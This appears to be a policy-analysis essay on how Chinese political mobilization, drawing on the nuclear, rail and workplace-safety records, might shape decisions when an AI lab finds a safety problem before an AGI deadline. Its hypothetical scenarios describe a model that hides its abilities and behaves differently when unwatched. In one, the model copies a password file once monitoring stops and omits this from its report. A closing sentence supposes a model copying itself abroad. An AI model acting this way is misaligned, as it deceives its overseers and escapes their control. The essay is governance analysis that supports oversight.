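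Premier Zhou is famous for telling the teams to be thorough and leave nothing to chance. He questioned engineers in detail before important tests, which gave them a chance to report problems directly to him. He had good reason to listen, because everyone would have known within minutes if the bomb had failed. Political leaders and engineers therefore wanted much the same thing from a readiness review.

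An AI program might lack that common interest. A model that has learned to hide its abilities can still score well on the tests that matter to its sponsors, so releasing it on time would look like a success. Also, readiness in the weapons programs mainly meant that the device would work. The risk that a working device would do something nobody intended was much smaller for a bomb in the desert than it could be for an AI agent with access to computer networks.

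The Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966, badly damaged this system. Rival factions fought for control of the missile ministry, and designers lost authority because political activists distrusted experts. In 1968 a mob beat to death Yao Tongbin, a leading specialist in missile materials. Zhao Jiuzhang, who had helped start the satellite program, killed himself a few months later. Zhou drew up a list of scientists to protect, and the army took over parts of the weapons industry.

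Even routine engineering decisions became dangerous. Sun Jiadong, who led the technical work on the first satellite, later recalled that workers had put Mao badges on its instruments. The badges added weight and could cause overheating, but nobody dared take them off. Sun raised the problem with Zhou, whose tactful answer gave the engineers enough political cover to remove the badges. At the nuclear weapons base in Qinghai, investigators treated an accidental explosion as sabotage, which gave everyone there a strong reason to hide mistakes.

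The programs still tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967 and launched the satellite in 1970, so a successful launch is poor evidence that engineers could speak freely. After the Cultural Revolution, leaders restored the chief designers' authority. Rules from 1984 set up both lines of command for weapons development, and China's crewed space program still has a chief commander and a chief designer.

The comparison with private AI labs is weak in one important respect, because in the 1960s the state owned the factories and employed the scientists. According to The Star, the old model depended on a planned economy and administrative control, while the current one combines central coordination with market competition. An engineer at an AI startup can join another company, and a founder can refuse a state contract.

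The distinction between the two lines of command is still useful for thinking about AI because the leading labs often don't separate them. Liang Wenfeng at DeepSeek and Zhou Bowen at the Shanghai AI Laboratory each lead both the organization and its research. If the state gave either lab a deadline, the person responsible for the schedule would also make the final technical judgment, unless the program appointed a separate chief designer.

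### High-speed rail and the cost of haste

China's high-speed railway is a better test of how political deadlines affect safety, because it carried the public and had a serious accident. Liu Zhijun, the railways minister from 2003 to 2011, wanted to build the network extremely fast. The Beijing–Tianjin line opened a week before the 2008 Olympics. The Beijing–Shanghai line opened on 30 June 2011, the day before the Party's 90th anniversary and well ahead of the original schedule.

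On 23 July 2011 two trains collided on a viaduct near Wenzhou, in Zhejiang province. Forty people died and 172 were injured. A storm had damaged signal equipment on the line. One train stopped automatically and took more than seven minutes to start moving again. The faulty control equipment at Wenzhou South station kept using the last information it had received, which indicated that the track was empty, when it should have shown a red signal. The following train got a green signal and hit the first one at 99 kilometres per hour.

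The State Council's inquiry published its report that December. It found serious design flaws in the control equipment, which a design institute of a state-owned signal company had developed hastily and managed badly. The railways ministry had broken its own rules on bidding and technical review, and had allowed the equipment into service without proper trials on a working line. The inquiry also criticized railway staff for responding poorly after the storm. It held 54 people responsible, including Liu.

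These findings support the claim that haste made the railway less safe, but they do not prove that a political date caused the collision. The line through Wenzhou opened on 28 September 2009, three days before the 60th anniversary of the People's Republic, and the timing may have been deliberate. But the faulty equipment was not unique to that line, so general pressure to expand the network explains the equipment's approval at least as well as the anniversary does.

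Corruption and a conflict of interest also played a part. Liu had lost his job in February 2011 over corruption, and a court later gave him a suspended death sentence. His ministry built the railways, ran the trains and regulated their safety, so an engineer who objected to the new equipment had no independent regulator to turn to. In 2013 the government abolished the ministry and separated the company that runs the trains from the agency that regulates them.

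Leaders slowed the railway down. In April 2011, before the collision, the new railway minister announced that the fastest trains would run at 300 kilometres per hour instead of 350, which he said would be safer and cheaper. In August the cabinet ordered further speed cuts on other lines, suspended approval of new projects and started a national safety inspection. Trains between Beijing and Shanghai returned to 350 in 2017.

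The Chinese state can therefore reverse a prestigious program when its leaders decide to. The first cut came after a change of minister, and the stronger measures came only after 40 deaths. The engineers who knew of weaknesses in the equipment could not force a delay. High-speed rail has been very safe since then, even though the network has grown enormously, so fast construction need not lead to accidents if the approval process works.

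The ministry controlled the whole railway, while private AI companies compete and can choose their own testing methods. A startup that finds a flaw does not need a minister's permission to investigate it. However, railway engineers had a settled rule that equipment should switch to red when it fails, and the inquiry could show that the Wenzhou equipment had violated it. AI developers have no equally settled rule for a model that may be hiding its abilities, so their managers could more easily argue that an alarming result was ambiguous.

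### When Party secretaries answer for accidents

Political pressure can also promote safety. Since 2013 Xi Jinping has insisted that Party and government leaders share responsibility for workplace safety. Regulations from 2018 apply this to local officials from the county level up. The Party secretary and the head of government both have primary responsibility for workplace safety in their area, and either can lose a promotion or their job after a serious accident.

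Before this change, a Party secretary could more easily take credit for a factory's output and blame the mayor if it exploded. Now the secretary has a personal reason to pay for inspectors and close dangerous plants. The change matters because the secretary has more influence than the mayor over local priorities.

According to official figures, deaths in workplace accidents fell from about 69,000 in 2013 to about 21,000 in 2022, but the national trend cannot show how much of the improvement came from making Party secretaries responsible for safety. Deaths had already been falling for a decade by 2013, officials changed how they counted accidents in 2016, and the economy moved away from coal mining and other dangerous work.

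Better evidence comes from an earlier policy. In 2004 the central government gave each province limits on accidental deaths and made promotion harder for officials who exceeded them. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found that provinces that also tied city officials' promotions to safety had larger declines in reported deaths. But reported deaths clustered just below the limits, which suggests that some officials manipulated the figures.

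Fisman and Wang found in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (2015) that workers at companies whose executives had political connections died in accidents at two to three times the rate of workers at other companies. The gap was smaller in provinces where leaders needed to meet safety targets to win promotion. Connections apparently helped companies avoid safety rules, and officials were less willing to allow this when accidents could damage their careers.

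There is fairly good evidence that career incentives can reduce accidents, and also that they encourage officials to hide some. The evidence is weaker for the shared-responsibility rule, which came later and took effect across the country at about the same time, so researchers have no obvious comparison group.

In its present form, the rule would have little effect on AI research. It covers local leaders and accidents that injure or kill people, so it would not apply if a model deceived its testers but nobody was hurt. It also does not cover a company's own Party secretary, who is not one of these leaders. The Work Safety Law gives the main responsibility inside a company to the person who runs it.

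Officials could extend the idea by making a city's Party secretary answer for serious AI incidents. That would give a powerful person a reason to support a lab's safety team. But if the same secretary also had to deliver a model by a certain date, the effect would depend on which failure carried the larger penalty. A missed deadline is easy to see, while a city might be able to hide a bad test result, as some provinces seem to have done with deaths.

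### What Party reports from a Wuhan laboratory could show

Outsiders would find it hard to know whether a mobilized lab was cutting corners. Party organizations publish reports on their activities, but these are easy to misread, though they can seem to offer a rare view inside a lab. A dispute over the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which belongs to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is an example.

In October 2022 ProPublica and Vanity Fair published a joint investigation by Katherine Eban and Jeff Kao. It drew on the work of Toy Reid, a researcher for Republican staff on a US Senate committee, who had studied reports from Party branches at the institute, including the branch at its highest-security laboratory. He argued that the reports used a specialized political language that even native Chinese speakers could misunderstand, and that they pointed to a safety emergency in November 2019, shortly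 before the first known cases of COVID-19.

Much of the argument relied on two passages. In the first, a Party branch described the danger of opening test tubes that held viruses, and praised its members for going to the front line. Reid translated the phrase linking these statements as "every time this has happened", which suggests repeated accidents. The second described a visit by a safety official from the academy in Beijing, who conveyed instructions from Xi and other leaders and spoke of a "complex and grave situation" in safety work. Reid took this to mean that the leadership was responding to a specific problem at the institute.

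Translators and China specialists quickly objected. Many read the first passage as "at such times", meaning whenever staff did dangerous work, which did not imply that anything had gone wrong. They also pointed out that Chinese officials constantly describe safety as complex and grave, and that training sessions across the country routinely include instructions from Xi. By this reading, the visit was an ordinary safety meeting.

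ProPublica asked three other Chinese-language experts to review the first passage. All three considered Reid's translation plausible, but two said they would have translated the passage as a reference to the dangers of daily laboratory work. ProPublica stood by the investigation as a whole and added context on how hard the passage was to interpret. The branch report is weak evidence of an accident, because its wording would probably have been similar without one. The disagreement over the translation does not settle where COVID-19 came from.

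The reports established that the laboratory had a Party branch, that its members took part in safety work and that a senior official visited. They might also be good evidence of problems that staff mentioned openly, such as difficulties with equipment. Claims about a secret emergency need stronger evidence, such as an accident record, an unexplained closure or testimony from someone who was there.

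The same caution would apply to an AI lab. If its Party branch announced that members had "fought on the front line" to finish a model, or that the safety situation was grave, a careful reader would first check whether hospitals, banks and chemical plants used the same phrases in their reports that month. A warning that appeared only at the AI lab would deserve more attention. Private AI companies publish far fewer such reports than state institutes, and they have commercial reasons to keep quiet about accidents and delays, so their silence would be even harder to interpret.

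## Who would decide under an AGI deadline

If Beijing gave its AI labs a date for reaching AGI, a safety researcher who found a serious problem shortly beforehand could probably get a pause of a few days, but not one of several months. People who expect officials to simply overrule the researcher rely on four premises:

1. Beijing would mobilize its labs to reach AGI by a set date.
2. Mobilization would move the important decisions from the lab to officials above it.
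3. Those officials would have to answer for a missed date.
4. Safety researchers could advise the officials but could not stop the work themselves.

The claim about researchers' powers has the best support, and the claim that Beijing would mobilize has the weakest. The argument also rests on a rarely stated assumption that officials would care more about meeting the deadline than about a researcher's warning, since they might be able to overrule the researcher and still decide not to.

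### Is Beijing already pursuing AGI?

Johnson (2025) argues in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* that the Chinese leadership has been moving toward AGI for years. In this account, the 2017 national AI plan made general intelligence a research target, and in 2018 Xi Jinping urged scientists to enter AI's uncharted areas. In 2020, the Beijing city government and two ministries backed the Beijing Institute for General AI, which aims to build agents with core human mental abilities. In 2023, the city adopted measures to explore new paths toward AGI. In April 2025, a few months after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Xi told the Politburo that China had to seize the opportunity and win the advantage in AI. The State Council published its AI+ plan that August, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

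Johnson also gives a good reason to doubt that China only wants practical applications. Using AI in factories and hospitals brings in revenue and political support, which can help fund research on more advanced models, so an official who talks only about factories may still want AGI.

A centralized push is much harder to find. No public plan names a lead lab for AGI, pools the country's processors for one training run or sets a date. The dates in the AI+ plan are for adopting AI, and China could meet them with models no better than today's. *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, an American Affairs essay on Chinese industrial policy, gives the targets as 70% integration of AI in six areas by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

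The big state funding programs also support AI in general. The national AI investment fund started with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion), and provinces that want national capital usually have to add their own money. The Bank of China has announced a 1 trillion yuan program that covers every part of the AI industry.

American Affairs concludes that the central government has not settled on one approach and is letting several develop. The chief executives of Moonshot and Zhipu expect to reach AGI by scaling up language models. Other Chinese researchers expect it to come from robots and vehicles that learn from the physical world. A third group, probably the most influential, sees AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, which mainly benefits those who find good uses for it. An official with that view has little reason to set a deadline for AGI.

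Other recent accounts also put adoption first. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials as focused on widespread domestic use that they can monitor and steer. *China is running multiple AI races* (Brookings, 2026) attributes Chinese developers' different priorities partly to Beijing's policies and partly to constraints on the industry.

The best new evidence for Johnson's side is the 15th Five-Year Plan, which the National People's Congress approved in March 2026. It mentions *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the term that many translators render as AGI. Officials' promotions depend partly on carrying out the plan's priorities, so even a short reference can direct money and attention. But this one takes up less than half a sentence in a document of about 140 pages that mentions AI more than fifty times. A government about to reorganize its science system around AGI would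 presumably have written more.

The translation is also in dispute. *Tongyong* can mean "general" as in "general intelligence", but it is also the ordinary word for "general-purpose". Read that way, the plan may refer only to AI that handles many kinds of task, as today's chatbots already do.

Some of Johnson's examples fit the weaker meaning better. In June 2025 the industry ministry told its units to plan for both *tongyong* large models and industry-specific ones, where the word clearly means not tied to one industry. Inner Mongolia held a *tongyong* AI contest in 2023 that drew more than 120 companies, and one in Anhui drew more than 300 teams. Both were contests for applications, and the entrants were probably not trying to build a machine as capable as a person. The stronger meaning fits the Beijing Institute for General AI and Beijing's 2023 measures, which cover systems modelled on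 the brain. Because the term's meaning depends on the document, counting how often it appears is not very informative.

People who want AGI may mean different things by it. Researchers at Chinese labs described it to Graylin and colleagues as AI that is "smart enough to do human work", and as one long-term goal among several. That definition doesn't make clear when a lab has reached AGI. A ministry setting a deadline would first have to choose a test for whether a lab had met it, and that choice could affect safety as much as the date does. If the test measured only how much work a model can do, a model that hid things from its developers could pass.

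On current evidence, AGI is an official aim in some sense, but Beijing has no centralized program to reach it. This could change fairly quickly, because the government already knows how to organize such a program and its leaders sometimes use the language of mobilization for AI. A clear American lead might persuade them to start one, as might domestic progress on systems that improve themselves. jacquesthibs (2026) notes in *Trump on superintelligence* that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". If leaders came to believe that the first country to build such a system would keep its lead, they would find a deadline much more attractive. Their current emphasis on sharing open models suggests that they do not yet see a lead of a few months as decisive.

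A lab could also face a deadline without any mobilization. A founder who has promised investors a model by December may be as reluctant to stop in October as a ministry would be, and the safety team has no more power over the founder than over the ministry.

### Would the decisions move above the lab?

A national program would take some decisions away from the lab. Current rules for state research projects require a ministry to approve any major change, and an AGI program would probably have a similar rule. But officials could not manage the training themselves, so they would depend on the lab to choose the data, interpret the tests and decide when to go back to an earlier saved version of the model.

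The premise is therefore mostly right about long delays but mostly wrong about short ones. A researcher who wants four days to repeat a test needs only the lab's agreement, and the lab can make up the time later. Stopping for three months would break the schedule, so the lab would have to ask the ministry.

Founders might keep more control than expected. Liang Wenfeng holds nearly all the votes at DeepSeek, so the state could not vote him out at a shareholders' meeting. Officials would also have reason to leave a successful founder in charge, since they would want the lab's best engineers to stay.

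Still, a founder who accepted the state's help would find it harder to refuse later requests. Graylin and colleagues report that DeepSeek's valuation rests partly on an expectation that the state will underwrite its long-term success. If a dispute with a ministry weakened that expectation, Liang could have trouble paying for the next model even if he kept all his voting power.

### Who would answer for a missed date?

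Mid-level officials, such as a ministry's program managers and the leaders of the lab's city, would probably be under the most pressure to meet a deadline. According to American Affairs, provincial and city officials advance by delivering visible achievements in priority industries during their time in office. A model finished on time is such an achievement, but an official who agrees to a delay that prevents an accident may have no visible result to point to.

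These officials have some reason to be careful. According to Graylin and colleagues, superiors assess regional leaders on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. An AI system that disrupted a city's hospitals or banks would badly damage at least one of these. But when officials have to decide, they are weighing an accident that might happen against a deadline they would certainly miss by waiting.

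National leaders, by contrast, would have set the deadline and could move it without anyone's permission, although this would be embarrassing if they had announced it publicly. They have slowed prestigious programs before, as they did with high-speed rail in 2011. A warning would therefore be more likely to persuade them than to persuade the people who have to pass it on. But a program manager who expects blame for a delay can describe an alarming result as a minor technical problem, and the leaders may never learn that they had a reason to consider delaying.

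### Would good advice be enough?

The premise that safety researchers cannot stop the work is the best documented of the four, but it may matter less than it seems because officials could take the researchers' advice.

Leaders rely on a few scientists to explain advanced AI to them, and several of these scientists are worried about it. In April 2026, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin joined Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others in London for a three-day meeting on AI-enabled attacks, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The participants signed a statement warning that attackers with limited skills could have some state-level hacking methods within a year. In an interview published in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) under the heading "Better slow than sorry", Zeng Yi of Beijing-AISI argued to a commentator from the Party's main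 newspaper that safety should come first in developing superintelligence.

If three or four such people told the Politburo that a model was unsafe, officials who went ahead would take a considerable personal risk. They could not easily dismiss the warning as foreign propaganda or replace the experts with others of the same standing.

But most of these scientists are outsiders, so they would need someone in the lab to show them the test results. A secret national program would make this harder, and its chief scientist would probably reach the leaders first.

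Experts also disagree. Some Chinese scientists doubt that language models can lead to AGI at all, and one of them might sincerely attribute an alarming result to a badly designed test. An official who wanted to keep to the schedule could therefore ask a less worried scientist rather than reject scientific advice.

### Controllable by people, or by the Party?

The best reason to think officials might listen is that the Party does not want AI it cannot control. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi said that AI should be "secure and controllable" and "always under human control" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses, and for constant improvement of measures to "forestall loss of control". A leading safety researcher there joked that Xi's comments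 on safety "could have been written by me", according to Graylin and colleagues.

These lines would help a researcher persuade an official, since few officials would want to argue with them. They are less useful as a guide to what the official should do, because *kekong*, the Chinese word for "controllable", has several meanings in policy documents. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS explains in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments on the speech, that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. When Xi asked for "autonomous and controllable" AI hardware and software in April 2025, the phrase was mainly about reducing China's dependence on foreign suppliers.

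Xi was more specific in July 2026, when he used the term *shikong*, or loss of control, about AI in particular. Arcesati knows of no earlier time he had done so, though in January he had used the term about future technologies in general. He also distinguished between AI's "inherent" and "secondary" risks. Arcesati thinks this could reflect concern about flaws in the models themselves, but finds it unclear whether Chinese leaders worry about alignment in the way that safety researchers do.

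Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, sees a modest but real change in the attention Chinese leaders give to AI safety. Their earlier speeches tended to mention it near the end or in a general list. Lu argues in DigiChina that decision-makers saw the dangers of advanced models as distant when Chinese models lagged behind, but that those models are now close to the best. This is encouraging for safety researchers because it suggests that leaders' interest could grow as the technology improves. However, China still puts only modest requirements on the underlying models.

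Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has been clearer about what worries the Party. On 13 September 2026 he published an article on AI in *China Cyberspace*, the internet regulator's magazine. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) summarizes his warning that hostile forces were using AI to spread rumours and stir up conflict, threatening China's "political, institutional and ideological security". He also discussed AI-assisted hacking, foreign spying and leaks of sensitive data.

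In most of Chen's examples, the danger comes from people who use AI against the state, so "control" for Chen mainly means the Party's control. The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact* (2026) describes the fear that a fake video of Xi could spread instantly and cause unrest, and reports that Chen wants tighter Party control over AI. Puel's *La grande peur de Xi face à l’IA* (2026) also finds that the Party worries most about its hold on politics. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) contrasts this worry with American fears of rogue AI.

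Chen's proposals could still help with other dangers. He wants stronger security reviews, a supervision platform that monitors risks and gives early warnings, and faster work on laws that cover AI research as well as its use. Unlike the current rules on public AI services, a law that covered research could give a regulator power over a training run, even if officials passed it mostly out of concern about fake videos.

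Chen also wants both speed and safety. In the English translation of the article in Cowhig's (2026) blog post, *2026*, Chen calls for China to use its ability to "mobilize nationwide resources" while treating security as "the baseline requirement". Taken literally, this means a model that fails on security should not go ahead. Chen does not explain what officials should do if meeting the baseline would make them miss the deadline.

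In November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning that in an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that conflict with people's expectations and threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The warning may not signal a change of policy, and it did not come with a call to slow down.

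A model loyal to the Party can still be dangerous, because it could help officials do great harm to other people if it did whatever they asked. But the Party and safety researchers mostly share an interest in preventing models from evading oversight, since a model that deceives its testers about hacking could also deceive its censors about politics. Researchers could truthfully tell a Party secretary that they no longer know how the model will behave when nobody is watching, which would probably be more persuasive than warning about existential risk.

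This approach has two weaknesses. Officials might respond by running the usual political tests, and a model that behaves well under observation would pass them. They might also tighten control over the lab by sending inspectors, restricting access and forbidding staff to discuss the problem, while training continues. The Party's fear of uncontrollable AI is therefore a good reason to expect officials to take a warning seriously, but a weaker reason to expect a delay.

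### Six weeks before the date

Suppose Beijing has set a deadline for AGI and a lab has six weeks left. Testers give the lab's model a maintenance job on a simulated network. The model follows its instructions while the monitoring software is running. When the testers let it discover that the software has stopped, it copies a file of passwords in 11 of 50 runs and leaves this out of its report.

The head of safety wants to stop training for three months to find the cause. The head of research thinks the test may be misleading and would rather run more tests while training continues. Who would settle this depends on the kind of organization. No Chinese lab has had such a dispute in public. "Documented" and "inferred" mean the same here as in the earlier comparison of the two institutes.

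In a startup that its founder controls, the result might travel like this:

1. The head of safety tells the founder, probably the same day. Inferred, because the leading startups have not published a binding procedure for such results.
2. The founder can stop the training at once, and the investors cannot prevent it. Documented for DeepSeek as far as votes are concerned.
3. Nobody has to tell the company's Party secretary. Documented, since the Party's rules give its organizations in private firms no general right to a hearing. An engineer who is a Party member might mention it anyway, which is inferred.
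4. The company probably does not have to tell the internet regulator. Inferred. Companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but a test on a simulated network has harmed nobody, and the model is not yet public.
5. If the company has signed a state contract for the model, it needs a ministry's approval for a three-month delay. Documented for existing national research programs and inferred for this one.
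6. The ministry can refuse and withhold payments, and it can ask state-linked suppliers to cut the company's computing power. But it has to persuade the founder to restart the training. Inferred.

A founder who takes the result seriously can therefore stop first and argue with the ministry afterwards. If the founder sides with the head of research, the head of safety has few options. If the company had put the training run through an ethics committee, the committee could suspend the project. Otherwise the head of safety would have to write to a regulator, and would probably lose their job for it.

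In a state-backed institute, the director has less freedom:

1. The head of safety tells the director. Inferred. At the Shanghai AI Laboratory the director is also the chief scientist, which is documented, so one person would weigh both the schedule and the evidence.
2. The director pauses the training for a few days to repeat the test. Inferred, because the institutes' charters are not public.
3. For a three-month stop, the director needs someone else's agreement. In an institute under a Party committee's leadership, this would be the committee, which is documented as a general rule. In other institutes it would probably be the council or the city government, which is inferred.
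4. The city cannot move a national date on its own. Documented for Shanghai, whose Party committee promised in July 2026 to act in line with unified national arrangements.
5. If higher officials disagree with the director, they can appoint another. Documented for many public institutions, but inferred for the Shanghai lab and BAAI because their legal form is not known.

The director's best chance is to use the few days in the second step well. If the repeated test gives the same result, a well-known scientist can take it to the city's leaders and ask them to raise it in Beijing. If the new result is ambiguous, the director would have to ask for a long delay on weak evidence, and may prefer not to.

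In a program that the central government runs directly, the lab is only one of several participants:

1. The lab reports the result to the program's technical head and to the agency that manages the project. Inferred from the way current programs work.
2. The national ethics experts may give an opinion. Documented, but since 2023 they have worked under the Party's science commission, which would probably be leading the program.
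3. The lead ministry decides whether the project may change substantially. Documented for current programs.
4. Only the leaders who set the date can move it. Inferred from the rule that the Central Committee alone decides major national policies.
5. A Party organization that disagrees can ask its superiors to reconsider, but if they refuse it has to carry out the decision. Documented.

This route leads to the people who could most easily wait, but it may be too slow. If four offices in turn each took ten days to consult their experts and write a recommendation, the answer would arrive two days before the deadline, when the training might already be over.

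Whether training continues during the review could matter more than who makes the final decision. If it continues, anyone who delays the review helps the program meet its deadline, whereas an automatic pause would require the people who want to continue to make their case. The program's designers could write a rule for such a pause at the start, when they would give up little by doing so, but six weeks before the deadline somebody would have to ask for it as a favour.

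Foreign governments would probably hear nothing. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on what they now call "super intelligence" and a channel for AI incidents (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Lab researchers would presumably have no access to the channel, and Chinese officials would have little reason to report a failed test that revealed how advanced their model was. They would have a stronger reason if the model had copied itself to a server abroad, where the Americans might find it first.
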